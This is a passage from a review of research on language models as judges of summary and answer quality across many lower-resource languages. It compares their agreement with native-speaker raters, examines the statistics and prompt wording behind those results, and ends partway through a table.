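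The preference figure was higher for Chinese than for English, so the amount of text GPT-4 had seen in a language can't be the whole explanation. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 50 summaries per language. Even if we treat the summaries as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the preference figure is 0.12 to 0.53 in English, 0.32 to 0.70 in Chinese and 0.03 to 0.41 in Indonesian. The English interval overlaps heavily with both others. The true intervals are probably wider, because the 50 summaries come from five documents and one unusual document can change the result. Forde and colleagues, who class Indonesian as medium-resource, warn that their findings may not apply to other lower-resource languages.

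GPT-4's fluency ratings tracked human ratings fairly well in English but hardly at all in Chinese and Indonesian. This drop in agreement is too large to be explained by sampling error with 50 summaries. GPT-4's fluency ratings in Chinese and Indonesian were also almost unrelated to the human ratings on the other three criteria, so it wasn't simply giving higher fluency ratings to accurate content. The human raters did separate language from content. One Chinese summary by BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, got 1,336 for fluency but only 428 for being self-contained, because it read smoothly but its details were invented. A human summary of a classical Chinese text, written in the text's archaic style, got 1,315 for accuracy and 595 for fluency.

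Half of the summaries came from people and half from models, which affects how far the results apply to training. The raters generally placed the human summaries higher, by a wide margin in Chinese and Indonesian. GPT-4 placed the two groups much closer together, in line with the self-preference found in other studies. This disagreement wouldn't affect the labels when both summaries come from one model, so GPT-4 could be a better judge in preference training than it was here. But two summaries from one model tend to be close in quality, which makes them harder to judge. Ten of the 45 pairs per document compare summaries from two different models. Separate results for those pairs would be more useful to a developer, but the published correlations cover all ten summaries together.

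Forde and colleagues also don't report how often their raters agreed with one another, so there is no human benchmark for the models' agreement scores. The English and Chinese raters were students at a university in the United States, while the Indonesian raters lived in Indonesia and had at least a college degree, so the differences between languages could partly reflect who did the rating.

### Ten languages, one summary at a time

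In *METAL*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested language models as judges on 1,000 news summaries, 100 in each of ten languages. For each article, they had GPT-4 write one good summary and one deliberately bad one, then kept one of the two at random. Three trained native speakers graded each summary, as did OpenAI's GPT-4-32K and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's PaLM 2 Text-Bison, all released in 2023.

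Raters and judges graded summaries 0, 1 or 2 on linguistic acceptability (whether the text reads as if a native speaker wrote it), general content quality, and task quality (whether it captures the key information). They also marked whether a summary contained problematic content, such as offensive remarks, or hallucinations (claims the article doesn't support).

The table shows GPT-4's F1 scores against the majority grade of the three raters. The scores are for the more detailed of two prompts, which came closest to the raters overall. The figures in brackets are the average F1 between pairs of raters.

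| Language | Linguistic acceptability | Task quality | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.71 (0.89) | 0.71 (0.77) | 0.95 (0.89) |
| Bengali | 0.22 (0.81) | 0.64 (0.78) | 0.72 (0.97) |
| Chinese | 0.85 (0.94) | 0.76 (0.82) | 0.88 (1.00) |
| English | 0.82 (0.86) | 0.59 (0.77) | 0.85 (0.85) |
| French | 0.81 (0.99) | 0.86 (0.90) | 0.90 (0.97) |
| Hindi | 0.61 (0.87) | 0.66 (0.78) | 0.88 (0.90) |
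| Japanese | 0.47 (0.95) | 0.86 (0.99) | 0.96 (0.99) |
| Russian | 0.80 (0.98) | 0.96 (0.94) | 0.94 (0.99) |
| Swahili | 0.76 (0.82) | 0.87 (0.84) | 0.89 (0.93) |
| Turkish | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.63 (0.87) | 0.86 (0.84) |
| Average | 0.68 (0.91) | 0.75 (0.85) | 0.88 (0.93) |

GPT-4 was close to the raters at spotting unsupported claims but much further from them in judging whether the language was natural. It also judged Chinese and Indonesian fluency poorly in the pairwise study, although here Chinese was its best language for naturalness. General content quality, for which raters also looked for non-native phrasing, followed the same pattern, with an average of 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the raters. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* reports a similar split in a study of legal headnotes, which are short summaries of court decisions. The judge's scores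 had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete points, such as which articles of law a headnote cites, but only 0.07 on clarity and coherence.

These results suggest that, in the Swahili hospital example, the judge would probably detect the false claim about the whole building closing but might be poor at identifying which summary a Swahili reader would find clumsy. Such a judge could be adequate for a developer who mainly wants accurate summaries, but not for one who wants the model to write better Swahili.

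Scores did not follow the amount of digital text available in each language. Swahili scored well on every measure in the table, while Japanese, which has far more digital text, was second worst for linguistic acceptability. GPT-4's task-quality score was lower in English than in any of the other nine languages. PaLM 2 was even more uneven, scoring 0.38 for task quality in English and 0.90 in Swahili with the detailed prompt. Something about the scores probably favours Swahili, since it is hard to believe that these judges were better at assessing Swahili summaries than English ones.

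The likeliest culprit is the measure. Hada and colleagues used weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the labels in proportion to how common each label is. If raters give a share $s$ of summaries the top grade, a program that always prints the top grade has precision $s$ and recall 1 for it, and a weighted F1 of

$$s \times \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

When 90% of the grades are the top grade, that figure is 0.85, about what GPT-4 scored on Swahili task quality. In some languages, raters gave one grade so often that the kappa between them was 0 even though they nearly always agreed. A high score for one language may therefore mean only that its raters gave almost everything the same grade.

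GPT-4's scores for problematic content are weak evidence that it agrees with human raters. The raters found no problematic content in 95% of the summaries, so a program that always answered "absent" would average at least 0.93 across the ten languages. GPT-4 averaged 0.90 with the detailed prompt and 0.94 with the simple one. Its hallucination scores are better evidence because raters found unsupported claims in 29% of summaries. Always answering "absent" would score only about 0.6 on hallucinations if the rate were the same in every language.

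The bracketed figures also make the judges look better by comparison, because they measure agreement between single raters, while GPT-4's score measures its agreement with the majority of three raters. GPT-4's higher score on Swahili task quality therefore doesn't show that it judged better than a person would.

The clearest failure was in Bengali, where GPT-4 scored 0.22 for linguistic acceptability and PaLM 2 scored 0.21, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 0.44. A plausible explanation is that the models used the grading scale differently. When one of the three raters dissented, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave the top grade too often and the middle grade too rarely, while GPT-3.5-Turbo often chose the middle grade. If Bengali raters gave many middle grades, GPT-3.5-Turbo would match them more often without understanding Bengali any better. A judge that grades too generously could still pick the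 better of two summaries, unless it gives nearly every summary the top grade. Hada and colleagues kept only one summary per article, so their data can't show whether GPT-4 could pick the better one.

The gap between English and other languages seems to shrink as models improve. With the simple prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo's F1 for hallucinations was 0.81 in English and averaged 0.57 in the other nine languages. GPT-4 scored 0.85 in English and averaged 0.89 elsewhere. On this one criterion the English advantage had disappeared by 2023, and newer judges presumably do at least as well. The Bengali and Japanese results are a reason not to assume the same for naturalness.

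The deliberately bad summaries were less bad than the researchers had hoped. Raters gave top marks for linguistic acceptability to 65% of the good summaries and 62% of the bad ones, and found hallucinations in 27% and 30% respectively. Task quality differed more, with 55% of the good summaries and 43% of the bad ones getting the top grade. GPT-4 was apparently not good at writing clumsily on request. The study therefore has fewer examples of really poor language than its design suggests, though a developer would expect such language from a weak summariser in a lower-resource language.

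The comments that raters and judges wrote also make the agreement scores harder to interpret. In one Hindi example, a summary reported that a president had praised an incident he had condemned. All three raters gave it the top grade for task quality, even though one of them called its quality very bad. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 both gave it 0 and wrote that it misrepresented the events. The F1 score counts both judges as wrong, although the mistake was almost certainly the raters'. In an Arabic example, PaLM 2's explanation did not match its grade. It gave a summary full marks for linguistic acceptability but wrote that the summary lacked natural rhythm and intonation.

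### Weak correlations in eight languages

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, got much worse results from a different judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Google released in late 2023. They took news articles in eight languages and had GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro each write a summary. Because ratings in an earlier round were too tightly clustered, they deliberately damaged a third of the data. They replaced words with their dictionary forms or shuffled sentences to make summaries less coherent, and swapped names or inserted an unrelated sentence to make them less complete.

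Three people scored each summary from 1 to 4 for completeness and for coherence, which included grammar and readability. Gemini received a prompt in the same format. Most raters were crowd workers, who first had to answer a question about the article in its own language. The study collected roughly 20,000 ratings. The table gives the Pearson correlation between Gemini's scores and the average human score, next to Krippendorff's alpha among the raters.

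| Language | Resource group | Coherence: Gemini | Coherence: alpha among raters | Completeness: Gemini | Completeness: alpha among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | High | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | High | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | High | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Arabic | High | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Turkish | Low | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
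| Ukrainian | Low | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Hebrew | Low | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Yorùbá | Low | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

Mondshine and colleagues sorted languages into resource groups by their share of the training data for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, with a cutoff of 0.1%. They made an exception for Arabic, which falls below the cutoff, partly because Arabic-speaking workers were easier to find. Chinese is in the high-resource group even though it also falls just below the cutoff.

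Even at the best correlation in the table, 0.23, Gemini's scores account for about 5% of the variation in human scores. Noisy raters can't explain correlations this low. Alpha for coherence was 0.32 in Arabic and Turkish, but averaging three raters removes part of the noise. If alpha is taken as the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of $3 \times 0.32/(1 + 2 \times 0.32) \approx 0.59$, and a perfect judge would correlate with it at √0.59, or about 0.77. In Hebrew, where the raters agreed best, the limit would be about 0.94, and Gemini's correlation was at or below zero.

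For coherence, Mondshine and colleagues report a pooled correlation with human ratings of 0.19 in the high-resource languages and 0.13 in the low-resource languages, which is some sign of a resource gap. The correlations for completeness are in the reverse order, at 0.08 for the high-resource languages and 0.12 for the low-resource ones. All four correlations fall short of a useful level by much more than these differences. English wasn't among the eight languages, so the study can't show whether Gemini judges English summaries any better.

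COMET, a much smaller model trained to score translations, beat Gemini in all four of these comparisons, with 0.32 and 0.18 for coherence and 0.13 and 0.24 for completeness. Mondshine and colleagues cite this result in arguing for models trained specifically for evaluation. Like ROUGE in the pairwise study, COMET compared each summary with a human-written reference, which Gemini did not have, so part of COMET's lead probably comes from the reference.

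The F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.9 for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 in 2023 can't be compared directly with Gemini's correlations of 0.1 to 0.2, so they don't show that the first two were good multilingual judges and Gemini a bad one. If human raters gave most summaries high grades, a judge that gave nearly every summary full marks could reach an F1 of 0.85 and still have a correlation near zero. The summaries, scales and raters also differed. Still, a third of the texts Gemini scored had shuffled sentences, uninflected verbs or misplaced names, and many of these flaws should have been easy to detect. Gemini's results are a reason to test a judge in Hebrew or Yorùbá before using it there, even if a different model has done well in Swahili.

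Gemini scored each summary on its own scale, and the published correlations pool different articles. A better test for preference training would measure how often Gemini gave the higher score to the summary that the raters had scored higher. The data could support this test, because each article has two summaries with human scores, which differed by about one point on average. A correlation of 0.1 over all summaries makes frequent agreement unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

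### Newer judges without an independent human check

*Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (Palen-Michel and Lignos, December 2025) used a much newer judge on languages with far less data, including Khmer, Lao, Shona and Sorani Kurdish. The judge was M-Prometheus, an open model from 2025 built on Qwen 2.5 and trained to evaluate text. Its developers trained it mainly on six languages and tested it on about 30, most of them well supplied with data. Palen-Michel and Lignos had no human raters because, they say, rating even some of their languages would have cost thousands of dollars they didn't have. Instead, they compared M-Prometheus with ROUGE and with BERTScore, which measures how similar a summary is in meaning to a reference.

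mT5, an older and smaller model that the researchers had trained on summaries in many languages, generally scored higher on ROUGE and BERTScore. The judge, M-Prometheus, tended to give higher scores to Aya Expanse, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. In English, M-Prometheus's scores rose roughly in line with ROUGE scores. In the less-resourced languages, its scores varied more widely, and summaries it gave a 4 or 5 had, if anything, slightly lower ROUGE scores than those it gave a 3.

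Palen-Michel and Lignos conclude that the judge may be less reliable in these languages, but say it might instead be detecting qualities that the other measures miss. Without human ratings there is no way to tell. ROUGE is not a reliable way to settle the question. In Hebrew, for example, Mondshine and colleagues found that summaries with higher ROUGE-1 scores tended to get lower human ratings, with a correlation of −0.31 for coherence. Comparison with the reference summaries also favours mT5, because it learned to write in the style of the news datasets they came from. M-Prometheus's choices would be correct, and the two older measures wrong, if readers of Khmer or Lao preferred the longer-trained general model. But if M-Prometheus just favours the style of large models, a summariser trained on its choices would learn that style whether or not Khmer readers wanted it.

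Human assessments aren't always independent of models either. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) built MSumBench, a collection of English and Chinese summaries from several subject areas with percentage scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. People made the assessments with help from a debate about each summary between several model agents. This could well catch errors that a tired reader would overlook, such as the one in the Hindi summary with the president's praise. But a judge could also match the labels because it assesses summaries the way the debating models do. Such labels are therefore less suitable than unaided ones for measuring how far a model agrees with people who read without help. MSumBench also covers only English and Chinese, neither of which is short of data.

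### From scoring summaries to training on them

These experiments measured how well a model evaluates summaries. None used the judge's verdicts to train a summariser, which Lee and colleagues did in English, so it remains an inference that those verdicts could help train a better Indonesian or Yorùbá summariser.

In *Optimizing Abstractive Arabic Summarization via RLHF and DPO with Llama 2*, Kahla and Yang trained an English-oriented model on preferences between Arabic summaries, but the preferences came from three human raters. The model was the smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, which they also trained on Arabic news summaries. They kept the instructions in English because the model was English-centred. For the preferences, they reused scores from an earlier study in which the three raters had assessed the output of six summarisers. After cleaning, 97 articles remained, with 1,746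 individual scores. Kahla and Yang used these scores to train a reward model for reinforcement learning and to build pairs for direct preference optimization.

Kahla and Yang's dataset illustrates how little human feedback is available even for Arabic, which Mondshine and colleagues count among the high-resource languages. It has 2,309 preference records after the removal of duplicates, compared with nearly 65,000 English comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. Some of those records may not be real preferences. Kahla and Yang report 153 comparisons per article, which is the number of ways to pair up all 18 scores (six summaries, three raters). Six summaries make only 15 pairs, or 45 if each rater compares them separately. They therefore seem to have also compared one rater's score for a summary with another rater's score for a different one. If so, a strict rater's 3 would lose to a lenient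 rater's 4 regardless of the quality of the texts.

The best reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, far above any result in the studies of model judges. That model was XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual text encoder trained on scores from the same three people. The test was probably too easy as well. Kahla and Yang shuffled the records before setting aside 20% for testing. If they shuffled individual scores, as their description suggests, then about 96% of the test records were for summaries that had another rater's score in the training data. Judges such as GPT-4 and Gemini weren't trained on these raters' scores, so the 0.88 doesn't measure how much better human feedback would be than a model's choices in Arabic.

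## Agreement on other kinds of text and across many languages

Only one study has had a model judge and native speakers choose between the same summaries, and it covered 15 documents. Larger studies of this kind exist for chatbot answers. Telling good Hindi or Yorùbá from bad takes much the same skill in answers as in summaries. Judging accuracy is different, because a summary can be checked by reading its source article carefully, while an answer has no source article and checking it takes knowledge of the world.

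### Seven languages and twelve judges

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Norwegian, Hindi, Urdu and Yorùbá. They used 125 English instructions, including 25 to summarise a news article, and translated 20 of the remaining 100 by hand into the other six languages. Five models answered every instruction, giving ten pairs per instruction. Only the English set includes summarisation, so the results for the other languages cover questions and everyday requests.

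For each pair, an annotator with native or near-native command of the language chose A, B or a tie on five criteria, and wrote a reason for each choice:

- relevance (which answer does what the user asked)
- naturalness (which sounds more human)
- truthfulness
- safety (which is less harmful)
- overall quality.

The judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, answered the same five questions in one call, with instructions in the language of the pair. One annotator labelled each pair and a second person reviewed the label. Because nobody labelled the pairs a second time independently, the judges' agreement with humans cannot be compared with how often humans agree with each other.

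The table shows results averaged over languages and criteria. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100, and a missing or unreadable verdict counts as an error.

| | Macro-F1 | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best judge) | 49.4 | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.5 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.8 | 46.6% |
| Phi-4-mini (worst judge) | 21.5 | 25.7% |
| Always the majority label | 28.3 | 66.0% |
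| Always "tie" | 21.3 | 47.7% |

The majority-label program always outputs the most common label for a criterion in a language, without reading anything. It agrees with the annotators more often than eleven of the twelve judges do, because the annotators called 94.6% of pairs a tie on safety and 72.4% on truthfulness. Macro-F1 penalizes this strategy by giving the program zero on every label it never outputs, so it can't score above 33 where annotators used all three labels. Nine judges beat it on this measure. They can often tell a better answer from a worse one, but they also pick a winner in many pairs where the annotator saw no difference.

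Overall quality is the criterion closest to a preference label, and only 13.8% of its labels are ties. The best score on it is 51.0, but macro-F1 can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. In Hindi, only 4 of the 200 pairs were ties on overall quality, yet they count for a third of the score. Gemini scored 59.5 in Hindi. If it found none of the four ties, its F1 on the labels A and B averaged 89, and it chose the same answer as the annotator on nearly nine pairs in ten. The same calculation gives an upper limit for that average of 76 in Yorùbá, 72 in Urdu, 67 in Norwegian and 63 in English.

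Across all five criteria, the results by language are as follows.

| Language | Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro: macro-F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: raw agreement | Twelve judges: average macro-F1 | Majority label: raw agreement | Judges above the majority label's raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | 42.5 | 59.3% | 32.2 | 65.4% | 0 |
| French | 103 | 41.6 | 63.7% | 35.6 | 75.9% | 0 |
| Spanish | 86 | 48.1 | 69.1% | 37.4 | 70.5% | 0 |
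| Norwegian | 174 | 44.4 | 65.6% | 35.1 | 64.1% | 1 |
| Hindi | 200 | 65.5 | 83.1% | 52.0 | 60.7% | 9 |
| Urdu | 200 | 54.2 | 67.7% | 44.3 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Yorùbá | 200 | 49.7 | 73.2% | 31.4 | 69.4% | 2 |

The higher Hindi scores probably don't mean that these models judge Hindi much better than English. The extra English instructions don't explain the low English scores, because the English average hardly changes (31.8) when only the 19 instructions shared by all seven languages are counted. The texts and the annotators are more likely explanations. The English answers came from older models, and each language was labelled by a handful of annotators, who apparently had very different labelling habits. On naturalness, they called 2.5% of Hindi pairs a tie, compared with 95.1% of French pairs. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that differences between the languages can't be attributed to language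 alone.

Comparing judges within one language is safer than comparing them across languages, because the pairs and labels are the same for every judge. The judges' results differ most in Yorùbá. Gemini and GPT-5 (46.4 macro-F1, 71.7% raw agreement) did about as well there as in other languages. Phi-4-mini gave a usable verdict only 1.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 12.9%, failures that a developer would notice within minutes.

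Qwen3-32B is a more worrying case because testing it in Urdu or English would not have revealed how poorly it judges Yorùbá. It had the highest macro-F1 of any judge in Urdu (54.8, with 66.2% raw agreement) and came second in English, but it came eighth in Yorùbá, with a macro-F1 of 34.3 and 37.1% raw agreement. About a quarter of its Yorùbá verdicts were unusable, and only about half of the usable ones matched the annotator's.

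On Norwegian text, nearly every judge except the smallest gave usable verdicts, but only Gemini beat the majority-label program, by just 1.5 points of raw agreement.

The studies of summaries suggested that models are worse at judging whether text is well written than whether its content is right. *PRIMEAPE* also suggests this, though less clearly than its averages imply. All nine of the stronger judges scored lower on naturalness than on relevance, Gemini by 18 points and GPT-5 by 13.5. But the French labels, 95% of which are ties, greatly lower the naturalness scores. Without French, the gap shrinks to about 13 points for Gemini and about 6 for GPT-5.

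A majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9, slightly below Gemini alone, so combining judges didn't help here. The five agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.46) more than with the annotators (0.28). In 12.8% of pairs, all five gave the same verdict on overall quality and the annotator gave a different one. Some of these cases are probably annotator mistakes, since each pair has only one human label. Even so, voting can't correct mistakes that the judges share, so a unanimous verdict doesn't replace the judgment of someone who reads the language.

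Reading the judges' explanations doesn't help much either. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to read 390 explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the answers, and say which answer each explanation favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers picked the judge's choice for 87% of the explanations and the annotator's choice for 2%. The explanations nearly always fitted the verdict, whether or not it was right.

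(The wording of the prompt also changed which judge came first, and most judges favoured longer answers more than the annotators did.)

### Single verdicts and leaderboards

*PARIKSHA* used an older judge, GPT-4-32K, but collected three human verdicts on every item, so agreement among the human raters can serve as a benchmark for the judge. Native speakers of ten Indian languages wrote 20 questions in each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture, including one on why film actors rise in politics in the states around Karnataka but not in Karnataka itself. Thirty models generated the answers, though not every model was used in every language. Workers from across India, many from rural and marginalised communities, compared the answers in pairs on their phones. They also scored 2,880 answers individually for language, task quality and hallucination. GPT-4 did both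 tasks with similar instructions.

| | Choosing between two answers | Scoring one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa among the human raters | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Fleiss' kappa between GPT-4 and the human verdict | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Kendall's tau between GPT-4's and the humans' ranking of models | 0.76 | 0.65 |

When choosing between pairs of answers, GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because its verdict was compared with the combined verdict of three people. Still, preference training uses pairs, and the result is encouraging for a 2023 model. When GPT-4 scored answers one at a time, its agreement with people fell much more than people's agreement with one another did. Studies that found models to be weak judges of non-English summaries by having them score one summary at a time may therefore have underestimated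 how well the models would choose between two.

Local knowledge also affected agreement. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4's kappa with human raters was 0.55 on the health and finance questions and 0.44 on the cultural ones. The human raters also agreed less with each other on the cultural questions (0.50 compared with 0.57), so part of the drop comes from those questions being harder to judge. When judging a news summary, the model has the article to work from, which should help, but an article written for readers in Karnataka leaves out much of the background they already know.

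GPT-4 and the human raters agree much more closely on the ranking of models than on individual verdicts. A tau of 0.76 means that they put 88% of all pairs of models in the same order, assuming no tied ranks. The share of matching verdicts implied by a kappa of 0.49 depends on how common ties are. If A and B each made up 40% of verdicts and ties 20%, chance agreement would be 36%, and GPT-4 and the raters would give the same verdict on about 67% of comparisons.

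The leaderboard tolerates some judging errors for two reasons. First, each model's rating is based on many comparisons, so random mistakes largely cancel out. In Telugu, for example, each of 15 models was compared with the 14 others on 20 questions, which gives at least 280 comparisons per model. Second, the models differed so much in quality that even a crude judge could separate the best from the worst. GPT-4o was consistently at the top, while Llama 2 7B and the other small open models not tuned on Indian languages were consistently at the bottom.

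GPT-4's verdicts on pairs agreed very poorly with people's in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. Yet its tau for the Marathi leaderboard was 0.82, level with Malayalam and behind only Gujarati (0.85). A developer who saw only the leaderboard figure would have picked Marathi as one of the safest languages for AI feedback. In Bengali, agreement was low on the leaderboard too, with the lowest tau of the ten languages (0.66). These correlations are based on 12 to 20 models per language, so the order of the languages is uncertain.

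GPT-4 also declared fewer ties than people did. When human raters found invented claims in both answers, GPT-4 still chose a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. In the examples that the researchers read, GPT-4 was more easily misled than people by confidently stated inventions and worse at noticing grammatical mistakes in Indian languages. Declaring too few ties could be a serious problem in lower-resource languages, where a weak summariser will often produce two bad summaries. If the judge picks a winner anyway, the pair becomes a training label that may be a poor guide to which summary a reader would prefer.

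An earlier check in Swedish suggests another limit. Doostmohammadi and colleagues had raters assess English and Swedish answers, and found that GPT-4 was a much less effective judge when its prompt didn't include a reference answer. Developers who want AI feedback seldom have a reference answer for each article.

### Consistency across translations and agreement with people

Two studies seem to disagree on whether judges get worse as a language's resources shrink, but they measure different things, and both can be right. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3 over 25 languages, with particularly poor results in low-resource ones. The values in their main results are lower, averaging 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, found that judges' scores had almost the same correlation with human scores in high-,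 middle- and low-resource languages, at 0.80, 0.77 and 0.78.

Fu and Liu's kappa measures how well a judge agrees with itself across translations of the same text. On reading-comprehension questions, the verdicts in Spanish and German matched those in English best, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.61. Aya Expanse, which its developers trained specifically for many languages, was no more consistent overall than the general models, and larger models weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones.

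Their data include 142 summaries in each of several languages, among them Indonesian, Hindi, Thai and Turkish. All are reference summaries, so the right verdict was always "correct".

| Judge | Reference summaries accepted | Fleiss' kappa across languages | Implied match between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 68% | 0.35 | 72% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90% | 0.34 | 88% |
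| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 0.23 | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 0.17 | 59% |

The last column is calculated from the kappa formula and the acceptance rate. GPT-4o is easily the most consistent judge by kappa, while Aya Expanse, which accepted nearly everything, is the most consistent by plain matching. Neither figure measures how often a judge would pick the better of two summaries, because the judges never saw a worse one. The results still show that GPT-3.5 Turbo is unreliable, since it gave different verdicts on the same summary in two languages about 40% of the time, and at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

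*M-GATE* tests how well models translate. A model translates an English sentence into another language, for example Kinyarwanda, and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three small judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compare the original with the back-translation and score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning was preserved. To check these judges, three professional linguists scored 300 pairs by the same rules, 100 from each of three groups of languages. The languages are grouped by digital support, institutional standing and share of web text, with Spanish in the first group, Nepali in the second and Kinyarwanda in the third.

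The judges in this test read only two English sentences, whichever language the text passed through, so it's no surprise that their agreement with people hardly varies. Burkert and colleagues designed the test this way because they considered models unreliable judges of low-resource text, citing Fu and Liu as evidence. The near-equal correlations show that the English comparison works equally well for all three groups, but not that a model can judge a Kinyarwanda summary.

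The 0.78 for all 300 pairs is also a correlation between the mean of three judges and the mean of three linguists, and averaging removes noise. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 among the judges and 0.69 among the linguists. If we take these values as the reliability of one judge and one linguist, the correlation between a single judge and a single linguist would be about 0.65. The sample also included equal numbers of pairs from each quarter of the score range, while most scores in ordinary use are near the top. A wider spread of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach, so a developer who runs one judge on ordinary output should expect a correlation below 0.78, even in English.

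Another part of *M-GATE* is more informative about judging Kinyarwanda. For each of 30 languages, linguists wrote sentences, half of which contained a grammatical error, and models had to classify each sentence as correct or incorrect. One Finnish example, from outside the scored set, means "We were supposed to go to Thailand" but has the wrong case ending on the country's name (*Thaimaaseen* instead of *Thaimaahan*). Three of the five models that the linguists used for trials classified it as correct. Across 53 models released up to June 2026, the best correlation between a model's answers and the correct ones was 0.36, which corresponds to about 68% correct on a balanced set. Models that translated competently often did little better than guessing on this task, and most of their mistakes were missed errors.

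The linguists were paid for sentences that fooled models, and the researchers kept the hardest ones, so 68% greatly understates how models would do on ordinary clumsy writing. Faulty text may also be easier to spot next to correct text. But the result fits the low scores for fluency in Indonesian and linguistic acceptability in Bengali, and shows that the weakness didn't disappear with the models of 2023.

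### How many studies check the judge

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* indicates how little evidence there is. Its search of titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, as of November 2025 found 650 papers that mention language models as judges or evaluators. Only 49 of them also contained a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and 33 of those used a model to evaluate text.

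The implied 5% is only a rough guide. The search would miss a paper whose abstract mentions Hindi or Yorùbá but uses none of the general terms. The 650 must also include papers that aren't about model judges, since a third of the 49 were not.

Of the 33 papers, eight made no direct check of the judge, and some of the others checked it only in English. Little of this work bears on preferences between summaries. By the survey's classification, eight papers cover summarisation and nine have the judge compare or rank texts, but only two are in both groups, one of them the pilot by Forde and colleagues. OpenAI models served as judges in 26 of the 33 papers, and just one paper combined the verdicts of several judges. A result reported for "model judges" in a lower-resource language therefore often comes from a single version of GPT-4.

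Cost alone doesn't explain the missing checks. *PARIKSHA* paid its workers 10 rupees per judgment, so three judgments on each of 200 pairs would cost 6,000 rupees, or roughly $70 at 2024 exchange rates, before recruitment and training. *PRIMEAPE* paid $25 an hour and each pair took 12 minutes, so 200 pairs would cost about $1,000, including written reasons on five criteria.

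## How the wording and language of the prompt change the verdict

A developer who has paid for 200 labelled pairs of Swahili summaries still has to decide what to ask the judge. The answer affects the agreement figure, sometimes by more than switching to another model would. A prompt for comparing two summaries has six parts:

| Part | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Compare two Swahili summaries of a news article and choose the better one. |
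| Criteria | A good summary is accurate, covers the main points and reads naturally in Swahili. |
| Article | (full text) |
| Candidates | Summary 1: (text). Summary 2: (text). |
| Permitted answers | Choose 1, 2 or Tie. |
| Output format | Write only your choice, after the words "Better summary:". |

In the hospital example, summary 1 was clumsy but accurate and summary 2 was smooth but wrong. If the developer deletes the criteria, the judge has to decide for itself whether accuracy outweighs style. If the only criterion is natural Swahili, summary 2 becomes the right answer. Without the article, the judge could still compare the Swahili but would have no way of noticing the error. (The order of the candidates matters too, which is why Lee and colleagues ran every pair both ways.)

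### Small changes of wording

Lee and colleagues tested two prompts in English, a basic one that essentially asked which summary was better and a detailed one modelled on the instructions given to human raters. The detailed prompt raised agreement with people slightly, from 76.1% to 77.4%. It made no real difference when the judge had to choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers, where agreement was 67.8% with the basic prompt and 67.6% with the detailed one. They suspect that summaries gain more because their quality is harder to define.

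A judge that isn't allowed to answer "Tie" has to pick a winner. If readers call 14% of pairs a tie, about the rate for overall quality in *PRIMEAPE*, that judge can agree with them on at most 86% of pairs. Allowing ties only helps if the judge uses the option sensibly, which also depends on the prompt's wording.

Mikhailov and colleagues wrote three prompts that put the same five questions to each judge. All three allowed ties:

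- The expert prompt called the judge an expert evaluator, named the language repeatedly and used numbered answer lines.
- The definitions prompt defined each criterion in a few words.
- The questions prompt called the judge impartial and turned each criterion into a question.

The annotator called 99% of pairs of French answers a tie on safety, so always answering "tie" would have scored a macro-F1 of 49.8. GPT-4o-mini scored 40.8 with the expert prompt and 17.7 with the definitions prompt, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 34.8 to 48.0. The definitions prompt therefore seems to have made GPT-4o-mini declare fewer ties and Llama more. On overall quality, which is closer to a preference label, GPT-4o-mini scored about the same with both prompts (53.6 and 53.8).

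Strong judges were less sensitive to the prompt than weak ones. Averaged over the seven languages, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 varied by less than one point between prompts. The scores of small models could vary greatly, as these English results show. The percentage of usable verdicts is in brackets.

| Judge | Expert prompt | Definitions prompt | Questions prompt |
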